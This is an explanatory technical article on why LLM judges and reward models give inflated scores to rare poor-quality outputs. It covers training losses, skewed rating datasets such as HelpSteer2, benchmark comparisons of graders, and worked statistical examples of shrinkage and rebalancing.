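# Accuracy of LLM judges and reward models on rare low-quality outputs

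## What are learned graders, and why are poor outputs rare in their training data?

A learned grader is a model that scores another model's output. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) generate far more text than people can read, so they use graders to decide which answers to train on, which behaviour to reinforce and whether a released product still works. The two main designs are LLM judges and reward models. An LLM judge is a language model that has been prompted or fine-tuned (trained further) to write or select a score or verdict. A reward model is a language model trained on human ratings or preferences to output a number. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) call the judge a "generative model" and the reward model a "sequence classifier".

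Graders learn from example answers, most of which are acceptable. A grader trained on thousands of good answers and a handful of terrible ones tends to score the next terrible one too high. Research on long-tailed learning, where a few categories are common in the training data and others are scarce, offers two remedies, which are learning the features separately from the score and rebalancing the data used to train the scoring layer. Both require a grader in which the part that learns features can be separated from the scoring layer.

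### One answer, two graders

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked several models a popular test question, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, incorrectly answered two in a short, clear and grammatical reply.

A reward model takes a question and a reply and returns a number, such as 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. An LLM judge takes the same text plus an instruction to rate the reply from 0 to 4, and writes "1", perhaps after a few sentences of reasoning.

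Nearly all of the reward model is its backbone. The backbone processes the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and ends with a long vector of numbers, the features h. The scoring head is one small layer on top of it:

s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this layout for reward models trained at NVIDIA. The features come from the token that ends the reply, and a linear layer turns them into five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

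A toy case shows why the split matters. Suppose that h has only three entries, for fluency, relevance and factual error, and that the strawberry reply has h = (1, 1, 1). With w = (0.5, 1, −3) and b = 2.5, the score is 1. A backbone that misses the counting error produces h = (1, 1, 0), and the score jumps to 4. Now suppose that the backbone does register the error but the head gives errors a weight of only −0.5: the score is 3.5. From outside the two faults look much the same, since a wrong answer gets a high score either way. Refitting the head cures the weak weight. It does nothing for the missed error, because h then holds no trace of the error for a new weight to act on. (Real features number in the thousands and carry no such tidy labels.)

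An LLM judge that writes its score uses the language model's ordinary last layer instead of a separate scoring head. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own weight vector u_v, and the layer converts the products u_v·h into probabilities for the next token. The vectors for the tokens "0" to "4" serve as the scoring head, but the model also uses them to write digits in other contexts, such as dates and sums.

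The simplest way to get a score from those probabilities is to take the digit that the judge writes. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results, which gives values such as 9.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. This change raised its judge's result by 17 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a grader prefers the better of two answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) averages ten sampled digits when it uses closed commercial models as judges. The choice of method matters for poor outputs because an average also reflects the probability that the judge puts on lower scores. If a judge puts probability 0.6 on "4", 0.1 on "3" and 0.3 on "0", its most likely digit is 4, but the weighted average is 2.7.

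Written scores also have two practical drawbacks. Huang and colleagues found that judges often give identical scores to different answers, and that three fine-tuned judges failed to return a valid result 47 to 74 percent of the time when scoring answers one by one. Reward models avoid the second problem because they always return a number.

### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a grader's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the grader is from the right answers on its examples. Where people have rated each answer, the usual loss for a reward model is squared error:

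L = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

with sᵢ the predicted score and yᵢ the human rating. Predicting 3 for an answer whose rating is 0 adds 9 to the sum, and predicting 1 adds only 1.

Fine-tuning a judge on written scores normally uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ), where p(k) = exp(u_k·h) / Σ_v exp(u_v·h)

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to the correct token. If the true score is 0 and the judge puts probability 0.2 on "0", the loss is the same whether the other 0.8 is on "1" or on "4", even though 4 is the worse mistake.

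Preference data call for something else. Here people see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the score of the chosen answer, s_c, above that of the rejected answer, s_r:

L = −log σ(s_c − s_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A tie gives a loss of 0.69, and a two-point lead for the preferred answer gives a loss of 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. The same Bradley-Terry score can therefore mean different things for different prompts. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on the RewardBench answers, and no point in that range marks where "poor" begins. A "rejected" answer isn't necessarily poor either, because one answer in a pair is rejected even when both are excellent.

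How much this matters depends on the test. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same prompts and answers, and the best plain versions scored about the same on RewardBench, at 93.0 for squared error and 92.7 for Bradley-Terry. But RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, so a constant that drifts from prompt to prompt cannot affect the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers across prompts and kept the top 30 percent by score. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers kept using a model trained on ratings had a mean human rating 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those kept using a Bradley-Terry model. The pooled test is more relevant to picking out poor answers from a mix of prompts.

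A judge that is only prompted has not been trained on a set of ratings, so skewed ratings cannot directly explain its behaviour. It may still lean towards high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes generous ratings to how strong most answers look when judged individually.

### How skewed the ratings are

HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Wang and colleagues, holds 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, with ratings from 0 to 4. A 4 for helpfulness means the answer is completely in the spirit of the request, and a 0 means it missed the point altogether. Mean helpfulness is 2.87, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Coherence ratings are far more concentrated near the top of the scale, with a mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.65.

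Those two numbers limit the share of answers that can have very low coherence. Let d be the distance of a whole-number rating from 4. The quantity d(d − 1) is never negative, and it is at least 6 for ratings of 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.65² + 0.36² − 0.36, or about 0.19, so at most 0.19/6 of the answers, roughly 3 percent, can have a coherence of 0 or 1. By similar arithmetic, between 8 and 29 percent have a helpfulness of 0 or 1. Unhelpful answers are therefore a minority in HelpSteer2, and incoherent ones are nearly absent. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) drew an evaluation set of 500 cases from HelpSteer2 and used stratified sampling to guarantee at least 20 cases for every score on every quality. A simple random sample of 500 would be expected to contain at most about 16 answers with a coherence of 0 or 1.

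Counts per score make the pattern plainer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives them for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where an LLM judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

| Aspect | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 17 | 23 | 70 | 86 | 7,317 |
| Informativeness | 46 | 81 | 111 | 49 | 7,226 |
| Logicality | 118 | 842 | 174 | 26 | 6,353 |
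| Semantic consistency | 184 | 491 | 369 | 34 | 6,435 |
| Factuality | 377 | 300 | 479 | 85 | 6,272 |

Each row adds up to 7,513 answers. For fluency, 97 percent have the top score and 0.2 percent the bottom one, so cutting every score down to the size of the smallest would leave only 85 answers. Factuality is less extreme, with 5 percent at the bottom. In three of the five rows, the rarest score is 4 rather than the lowest score, because this judge seems to give 5 instead. A rare score (a score value with few training examples) therefore doesn't always mean a poor output, though the two often coincide. The scores also come from a judge and not from human raters, so if the judge was lenient, the last column includes some poor answers.

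### Why failures are scarce

Poor outputs are rare partly because capable models seldom fail badly, at least in some respects. The answers in the original HelpSteer dataset came from a single NVIDIA model and had a mean coherence of 3.30. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used several mostly stronger models and a few human writers. Mean coherence rose to 3.64, and they concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for such models. Mean helpfulness barely changed, from 2.79 to 2.87, and the spread of helpfulness scores grew from 0.98 to 1.27. The comparison is imperfect because the number of raters per answer also rose, from one to at least three, but it suggests that better models stop producing garbled text before they stop producing fluent answers that miss the point or get the facts wrong.

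Filtering removes more of the failures. The HelpSteer2 team dropped about 10 percent of their samples because raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues' slides on the dataset give the example of an answer rated 1, 2 and 4, which was removed. An answer with a mistake that one rater catches and another overlooks is the sort that would get both a 1 and a 4. Cleaning can also keep a failure at the bottom of the scale. When five raters gave 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the team kept three of the matching ratings and recorded a 0, where a simple average would have been 0.8. The net effect on the number of low scores is hard to guess, but filtering removes the failures that raters disagreed about.

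Filtering removes the worst outputs from preference data more directly. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark a pair "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, and Wang and colleagues excluded those annotations from the data. They report that the earlier collection effort had already excluded unsafe content.

Writing bad answers on purpose to make up for the shortage of real ones is surprisingly hard. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a synthetic set of 100 items whose makers wanted labels spread across the scale. For naturalness, the set has 36 "very natural" items and only 9 robotic ones, and robotic text was the hardest to construct convincingly.

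### Three meanings of "rare poor output"

"Rare poor outputs" can mean outputs that get a low rating, fail a check or fail in an unusual way, and evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the others.

A low rating, such as a helpfulness score of 0 in HelpSteer2, combines many faults into a single score and depends on where raters set the boundary between 0 and 1.

An answer either passes or fails a check. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a pass/fail question on safety and a box for incorrect information, and a program can check whether an answer keeps to a word limit. The strawberry reply fails any check of correctness but could earn a 4 for coherence. Failed checks can be common, since most answers fail when the task is hard enough. "Poor output" means an answer that the reference raters either place at the bottom of the scale or mark as failing.

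Some kinds of failure are rare in training data even when low scores are common. For example, the HelpSteer2 team removed prompts that called for code, so the dataset has no examples of dangerous bugs in programs. A grader can sometimes recognize a kind of failure missing from this data because its backbone brings knowledge from earlier training. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that a Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 92.8 percent on the safety part of RewardBench, although the dataset was not about safety. That benchmark tests choosing between two answers, though, so the result does not establish that the model would give an unsafe answer a low score when grading it alone.

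### Where a missed failure is costly

Data filtering is the most direct case. *JT-DA* (2025), which describes a model for analysing tables, uses an LLM evaluator to score candidate training examples from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 8.5. This scoring follows simpler automatic filters and is meant to catch poor examples they missed. If the evaluator gives a poor example a 9, the example goes into the training set and the new model learns to imitate it.

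When a grader's scores serve as the reward in training, training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. Simply selecting the highest-scoring answers has the same effect, and it can make a flaw that is rare among the samples common in the training data. Yasunaga and colleagues sample 200 answers per prompt and keep the one that their judge scores highest, for 50,000 prompts in each round. If one answer in 200 has a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence, about 63 percent of the sets of 200 will contain at least one such answer, and it will be a strong candidate for selection.

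In monitoring, a company uses a grader to score live answers and sends the low-scoring ones to a person. The relevant figure is the base rate, the share of live answers that are poor, which may differ considerably from the share in the grader's training data. If there are 100,000 answers a day and the base rate is 0.5 percent, 500 of them are poor. If the grader scores half of those three points too high, 250 poor answers a day reach users without human review, while the day's average score is off by less than a hundredth of a point.

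## How accurate are graders on poor outputs?

LLM judges often recognize good outputs far more reliably than poor ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on feedback for beginner programmers. Fourteen LLMs each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 LLMs then marked every item of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs and found 5,520 valid items and 453 invalid ones. Of the invalid items, 362 contained a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

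Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback, but they typically identified less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges relied on a prompt and had no special training as graders.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Take a judge that accepts exactly 96 percent of valid outputs and catches exactly 25 percent of invalid ones. If 90 percent of outputs are valid, its accuracy is

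0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.889

or about 89 percent. That sounds respectable, but a program that accepted everything without reading it would reach 90 percent.

Such a judge is also a poor guide to which of two models is better. Jain and colleagues express the share of outputs that a judge accepts as

P = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − d)

where g is the share of outputs that are valid, a is the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and d is the share of invalid outputs that it catches. With a = 0.96 and d = 0.25, this becomes P = 0.75 + 0.21g, so a ten-point change in true quality moves the judge's estimate by only two points. The human experts found 95.4 percent of the feedback from Claude 3 Opus valid, and 86.5 percent of the feedback from GPT-4. Our hypothetical judge would put them at 95.0 and 93.2 percent, a gap that a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

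The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the best result of the 14, but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the worst result. If 90 percent of outputs were valid, its accuracy would be 81 percent. It would seem worse than the hypothetical judge by that measure, even though it catches twice as many invalid outputs.

Gemini may have been stricter without being any better at telling valid outputs from invalid ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can be used to check this. It assumes that the judge gets a noisy impression of each output's quality, that the impressions of valid and invalid outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge accepts anything above some cut-off. On these assumptions, rates of 96 and 25 percent put the centres of the two curves about 1.1 standard deviations apart.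 Gemini's rates give the same distance, so the model attributes the difference entirely to a higher cut-off. Pooling the judges did not solve the problem either, since letting any four of the 14 veto an output raised detection of invalid outputs to only 30.9 percent.

### Error at each true score

Per-score error shows how far off a judge's scores are, which valid and invalid labels don't. It is the judge's score minus the human score, averaged separately for each human score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports it for three vision-language models (VLMs, which take images as well as text). The models graded 5,717 answers to questions about images, in 14 kinds of task from reading charts to assessing how a picture looks. One human annotator had scored each answer from 1 to 5.

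LLaVA-Critic is a small open model trained to grade. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general models given only a prompt.

| Human score | Answers | LLaVA-Critic (trained) | Phi-4 (prompted) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 641 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 707 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
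| 5 (highest) | 1,314 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| All answers | | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

All three judges scored the worst answers too high and the best answers too low, and the error changed sign near 4, the most common human score. This bias towards the common scores is called shrinkage.

Judges can only overrate an answer with a human score of 1, since that is the bottom of the scale, so the size of the error matters more than its direction. Phi-4's error on these answers is +1.98, almost the same as the +2 that a judge would get by giving every answer a 3. Phi-4 gave a 4 or a 5 to 47 percent of these answers, LLaVA-Critic to 37 percent, and Gemini to 16.5 percent. Some of these apparent mistakes are probably the annotator's, because a single person will sometimes give a 1 to a decent answer.

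A developer who relied on overall figures would choose the wrong judge. Phi-4 had the smallest mean absolute error of the three judges (the average size of the error, regardless of direction), at 1.005 points, and Gemini had the largest, at 1.122. Phi-4's mean error is also close to zero, because it scores poor answers too high and excellent ones too low, and these errors cancel. Only 11 percent of the answers had a human score of 1, so a judge can do very badly on them with little effect on its average.

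Gemini does better on poor answers, but it also gives low scores to more good ones. If a developer sent every answer that Gemini scored 1 or 2 to a person for review, the reviewer would see about 495 of the 641 worst answers, plus about 670 answers that the annotator had scored 4 or 5. With LLaVA-Critic, the reviewer would see about 290 of the worst answers and about 180 good ones. By the bell-curve measure, both judges separate the worst answers from the good ones by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for Phi-4. Gemini's lower error at the bottom of the scale again seems to come mostly from strictness.

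Attaching a margin of error to each score doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tried conformal prediction, which uses human-scored examples to put an interval around each of the judge's scores. They set the intervals to contain the human score 90 percent of the time, and for LLaVA-Critic they met that target overall. But the intervals contained the human score for 99.7 percent of answers scored 3 and only 53 percent of answers scored 1. Adjusting the intervals to whole scores raised the 53 percent to 88.9 percent, but the average interval for those answers then covered 3.75 of the scale's 4 points, which made it nearly useless.

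### Inflated scores for videos and charts

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, found a more extreme version of the problem in video grading. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5. The videos covered 16 aspects of quality, such as lighting, pacing and facial expression. The model's scores had a mean of 4.75, which is 1.10 above the human mean, and a standard deviation of only 0.20.

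The model's scores had a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so at most one of the 240 videos can have received a score of 2 or less, by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from the mean. If the human raters put more than one video at the bottom of the scale, the model overscored all but at most one of them. The high mean alone would not show this, because it could also come from overscoring mediocre videos.

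Part of this inflation came from how Tang and colleagues read the score. When they replaced the number the model wrote with a probability-weighted average, as in *ALMA*, the mean error fell from 1.10 to 0.55. Adding a rubric (a written list of criteria) nearly doubled the spread of these averaged scores but raised the mean error to 0.77. With the rubric, the model scored 15 of the 16 aspects too high, with the largest error on pacing (+1.68), and scored only rhythm too low.

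LLM judges inflate scores less when they grade charts. *VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of charts and dashboards on six qualities, including accuracy, readability and use of colour. Three crowdworkers rated each item and three experts reviewed the results. On a test set of 648 items, the mean human score was 3.13 out of 5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 3.89, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.87, GPT-4o 3.53 and GPT-5 3.36.

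In one example, human raters gave 1.67 to a chaotic treemap, a chart that divides a rectangle into smaller blocks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it 3.67, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave it 3.08 with a comment about its "excellent spatial organization".

### Graders that are too harsh

Some prompted judges give lower scores than people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.02 on the same charts, slightly below the human raters. It gave 2.94 to a dashboard that people rated 4.17, because of a single inconsistency in the data. In video grading, Tang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 points too low on average, and 0.58 too low with a rubric. Not every Gemini model scores low, since Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.64 on the charts.

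The prompt can have a far larger effect than the choice of model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on two computer-science exams from the same university. The computer vision exam had 570 students and a 35-point scale, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points. Two people had independently marked every student's work, and their totals differed on average by 2.61 points on the computer vision exam and 5.13 on the machine learning exam.

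The researchers compared a neutral prompt with a "strict" one that told the judge to award the minimum defensible score and included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer vision exam, 14 of 17 open-weights models (models anyone can download and run) had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35 with the strict prompt. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave practically every student zero, so they no longer overscored poor work, but their scores also didn't separate it from good work.

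On the machine learning exam, the same strict prompt improved seven of the 17 models. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked that exam too generously, and the strict prompt offset some of that generosity. On the computer vision exam, the neutral prompt had produced errors in both directions, none of them more than 1.68 points too high. The direction of a judge's average error therefore depends on the task as well as on the model and the prompt, and a correction that works on one exam can make the marks on another much less accurate.

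The accuracy of stronger commercial models declined less. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.5's average error on the computer vision exam rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17. Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt performed best. Its average error against the mean of the two human marks was 1.64 points, with almost no overall tendency to mark too high or too low. Its errors were still concentrated among low-scoring students, whose work the human markers also disagreed about more.

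### What training changes

The results for prompted judges have limited bearing on remedies that alter how a grader learns from its ratings. Studies that fine-tuned a judge and tested it before and after are more relevant:

| Study | Models | Training data | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,163 rated charts and dashboards | +0.76 (scale 1–5) | −0.02 |
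| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 480 pairs of videos | +0.61 (scale 1–5) | +0.16 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | five open models | about 3,900 marked exam answers | −5.9 to +9.5 exam points | +0.2 to +0.9 |

In all three studies, training removed most of the average error. But average error can fall without a judge getting better at telling good outputs from bad. For example, if a judge scores every output 0.76 too high, subtracting 0.76 from every score removes the average error but leaves the ranking unchanged.

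Subtracting a constant from every score could have delivered roughly three quarters of the improvement on charts. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean squared error was 1.045, and its uniform shift of 0.76 accounts for 0.76², or about 0.58, of that. Removing the shift would have left an error of about 0.47, while training brought the error down to 0.286. The rest of the improvement came from scores that tracked the differences between charts more closely, which matters for poor outputs. Subtracting 0.76 from the treemap's 3.67 gives 2.91, still well above the human score of 1.67, whereas the fine-tuned judge gave it 2.00.

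Training also widened the spread of scores. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation rose from 0.46 to 1.33, which leaves room for scores near the bottom of the scale. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's totals on the computer vision exam had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so it barely distinguished between students. Fine-tuning raised this to more than 7, compared with 8.0 for the human marks.

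The exam study also offers some evidence about large mistakes. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned the judges with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and tested them on 114 students from the computer vision exam whose work was not in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the worst model was more than 10 points off for 43 of the 114, even with a neutral prompt. Afterwards, no model was that far off for more than one student. The strict prompt also had less effect after fine-tuning, adding at most about a third of a point to the average error of judges fine-tuned on the human marks from both exams.

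A model trained to grade can still score poor outputs too high. LLaVA-Critic, one such model, had the largest overall upward error of the three judges in Kumar and colleagues' main test, and it scored the worst answers 1.73 points too high. But on a separate set of 8,726 image captions, with human scores averaged over at least three annotators, it gave a 1 to 99.6 percent of the captions with a human score of 1.

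Poor captions were common in that set. At least 47 percent must have had a human score of 1, given LLaVA-Critic's overall accuracy of 80.9 percent and its accuracy at each score. It also gave a 1 to 74 percent of the captions that people had scored 2, so most of its errors on those captions were scores that were too low. LLaVA-Critic can evidently give the lowest score when a caption plainly fails to match its picture. Its high scores for poor answers in the main test probably have other causes, such as faults it cannot detect or unreliable labels.

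Trained reward models for video also differ in whether they tend to score high or low. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of six existing models with human ratings. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 put most videos low on the scale, while VisionReward and VideoScore2 put many near the top. These positions are approximate because the researchers had to convert the models' different output ranges to a common scale.

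Many prompted judges, but not all, therefore score poor outputs too high. Judges that avoid this through a harsh prompt or a high cut-off reject good work as a result. Fine-tuning on human ratings from the same task looks like a better solution, and the best evidence for it here is the drop in large exam errors. The near-zero mean errors after training are weaker evidence, because Phi-4's mean error was also near zero even though it scored the worst answers two points too high.

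## Why does training pull the scores of rare poor outputs upwards?

A grader seldom has enough evidence to be certain how good an output is. An answer that people would score 1 and one they would score 4 can produce nearly the same features, so the grader has to give both nearly the same score. Training pushes that score to a value between the two, closer to the more common one. When most outputs are good, poor ones therefore get scores that are too high.

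### Squared error leads to the average rating

Suppose that many outputs in the training data have the same features h but different human ratings Y. If the grader gives them all the score s, the expected squared error is

E[(s − Y)² | h] = (s − E[Y | h])² + Var(Y | h)

E[Y | h] is the conditional mean, the average rating of outputs with those features. Var(Y | h) is the spread of the ratings around that average and does not depend on s, so the best score is the conditional mean. If 72 percent of the outputs with certain features are rated 4 and the rest are rated 1, the best score for every one of them is 3.16, including those rated 1.

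*REAL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) proves this for LLM judges that reason in writing before they score. It also proves that the conditional mean gives the highest possible Pearson correlation with human ratings, and that any stretched, squeezed or shifted copy of it gives the same correlation. For example, a judge that replaced its scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 would keep the same correlation. Many studies of graders report only correlations, so their results cannot reveal shrinkage.

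For linear regression, the statisticians Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give a formula for the average error at each true score y:

average error at y = (1 − R²)(μ − y)

Here μ is the mean rating, and R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The formula is exact when the average features change linearly with the true score. A reward model with a linear scoring head on fixed features fits this description if its training uses plain squared error.

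According to the formula, errors grow with a rating's distance from the mean, so when most ratings are high, poor outputs get the largest errors. HelpSteer2's mean helpfulness is 2.87, so a reward model that explained half of the variation would score answers rated 0 about 1.4 points too high and answers rated 4 about 0.6 points too low. For coherence, which has a mean of 3.64, the errors would be 1.8 points too high and 0.2 points too low.

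### Cross-entropy leads to the same place

Cross-entropy rewards a judge for giving each score its true probability. For outputs with features h, Bayes' rule gives that probability as

p(k | h) = π_k f(h | k) / Σ_j π_j f(h | j)

π_k is the share of training outputs with score k, and f(h | k) measures how often outputs with that score have the features h. With only two possible scores, 4 and 1, the formula simplifies to

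log [p(4 | h) / p(1 | h)] = log [f(h | 4) / f(h | 1)] + log (π₄ / π₁)

The first term on the right is the evidence from the output. The second depends only on how common the two scores are in training, so it is the same for every output. If 95 percent of the training outputs have a score of 4 and the other 5 percent have a score of 1, the second term equals log 19, or 2.94. The evidence for a 1 then has to be 19 times as strong as the evidence for a 4 before the judge assigns them equal probability.

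The score of a poor output also depends on whether the most likely score or the probability-weighted average is used. The average minimises squared error, as Chiang, Lee and Lukasik point out in *TRACT* (2025), but it is pulled towards the common score. The most likely score can be worse for a poor output, because it stays at the common score of 4 until the evidence for a 1 is overwhelming.

Switching the loss can still make a judge more accurate. Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to score answers without written reasoning. Its mean correlation with the reference scores across four test sets rose from 0.488 to 0.623 when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error on the weighted average and used that average as the score. But a perfect fit under either loss would contain the same π_k, so switching the loss does not in itself remove shrinkage.

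*Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Du, Song and Li, 2026) reports this effect in language models that accept images and write numbers as text. The tasks included estimating a person's age from a photograph and a film's rating from its poster. After ordinary fine-tuning on skewed data, the predictions clustered around the common values. Du and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has the same weakness if it rewards each prediction separately for being close to its target. The models produce numbers in the same way as an LLM judge, although these tasks don't involve grading text.

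### A worked example

Suppose that 95 percent of outputs deserve a 4 and 5 percent deserve a 1, and that the grader has a single feature x. This feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean +1 among good outputs and −1 among poor ones. The likelihood ratio for a 4 over a 1 is then e^(2x).

A typical poor output has x = −1. The evidence is e^(−2), or 0.135, which favours a 1 by more than seven to one. But good outputs are 19 times as common, so the odds of a 4 are 19 × 0.135 = 2.57 to 1, which is a probability of 0.72. The conditional mean is

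0.72 × 4 + 0.28 × 1 = 3.16

A judge that writes the most likely digit would write 4.

Training the same grader on equal numbers of good and poor outputs removes the factor of 19, which lowers the probability of a 4 to 0.12 and the score to 1.36. The table compares the two graders. Its last row shows their results on outputs in their natural proportions, with 5 percent poor.

| | Natural training mix (5% poor) | Balanced training mix (50% poor) |
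|---|---|---|
| Score of a typical poor output (true score 1) | 3.16 | 1.36 |
| Score of a typical good output (true score 4) | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Average score of all poor outputs | 2.92 | 1.67 |
| Average score of all good outputs | 3.90 | 3.33 |
| Mean squared error in natural use | 0.29 | 1.01 |

Balancing reduces the error on the typical poor output by 1.80 points and increases it on the typical good output by 0.34. Good outputs are so common that the absolute error at these two points, weighted by frequency, rises from about 0.13 to 0.36.

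The mean squared error over all outputs more than triples. Giving every output the overall mean score of 3.85 would produce an error of 0.43, so by this measure the balanced grader is worse than one that ignores the output.

### When shrinkage is the right answer

For an output with x = −1, the natural-mix grader's score of 3.16 minimizes the average squared error if the outputs it grades in use have the same base rate as its training data. The score is this high because 72 of every 100 such outputs are good.

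Real benchmarks can reward the common score in the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three prompted LLM judges a sample of HelpSteer2 answers. The judges matched the human rating exactly in 39 to 55 percent of cases, while predicting the same score for every answer matched it in 60 percent.

Shrinkage is the wrong choice when missing a poor output is worse than flagging a good one. Suppose a company in the worked example grades 10,000 outputs a day and sends any that score below 2.5 to a person for review. The grader with the natural mix catches about 160 of the 500 poor outputs and flags 64 good ones. The balanced grader catches about 420 poor outputs and flags about 1,500 good ones. The extra reviews are worthwhile if missing a poor output is more than about five and a half times as bad as reviewing a good one unnecessarily.

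Balancing adds no information in this example, though. Both graders rank the outputs in the same order, and the company could get the same decisions from the natural grader by raising its cut-off from 2.5 to 3.85. Balancing matters when the score's actual value affects the result, for instance when the score is a training reward or when a team has fixed the cut-off in advance.

### Three causes of high scores

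In the worked example, the error comes entirely from the mix of scores and an uncertain feature. A real grader may give a poor output a 3 because it has learned the score distribution, because it lacks features that reveal the failure, or because it learned from unreliable ratings. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

**The scoring head has learned the score distribution.** The features separate good outputs from poor ones reasonably well, but the scoring head adds a preference for the common scores. In the example, that preference is the constant 2.94. Subtracting it from the log odds turns 3.16 into 1.36 without retraining. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Balanced MSE, a version of squared error, corrects for the same mismatch between training and target distributions.

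The last layer of many language models has no separate constant for each token, and LoRA fine-tuning often leaves that layer unchanged. When both are true, an LLM judge's preference for writing "4" has to come from the backbone. A new scoring head can still offset this preference, provided the backbone's features also carry the evidence of failure.

**The model never learned features that distinguish poor outputs from good ones.** If x had the same distribution for both, the natural grader would score everything 3.85 and the balanced grader would score everything 2.5. Balancing would lower the scores of good and poor outputs alike by 1.35 points, so it wouldn't help separate them. Better features would lower the scores of poor outputs even without balancing. If the mean of x were +2 for good outputs and −2 for poor ones, instead of +1 and −1, the typical poor output would score 1.02 with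 the natural mix.

Skewed data also make such features harder to learn. If the poor outputs fail in 20 equally common ways, a set of 10,000 rated outputs contains about 25 examples of each. Learning to spot one kind of failure then reduces the squared error by at most 5 percent compared with giving every output the same score. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on skewed data tends to mix up the features of outputs with different scores, and that predictions become less certain where examples are sparse. Their experiments used photographs of faces and protein mutations, so they are stronger evidence for the general idea than for claims about text graders.

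**Unreliable training ratings raise the score that a grader learns to give poor outputs.** If raters overlook the serious errors in a third of poor outputs, giving those outputs a 4 and the rest a 1, even a grader whose features perfectly identify poor outputs will learn to score them all 2, the average rating they receive.

Noise in the test ratings can make a good grader seem lenient. If 500 of 10,000 outputs are poor, and raters give all of them a 1 but also mistakenly give a 1 to 190 of the good outputs (2 percent), then more than a quarter of the outputs rated 1 are good. A perfect grader would score the poor outputs 1 and the good ones 4, so its average error on outputs rated 1 would appear to be +0.83. This effect grows as poor outputs become rarer.

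Rebalancing would make matters worse here, because it gives extra weight to the 190 mistakes. A grader with perfect features would score good outputs 3.94 if it were trained on these ratings in their natural proportions, but about 3.35 if the two ratings were balanced.

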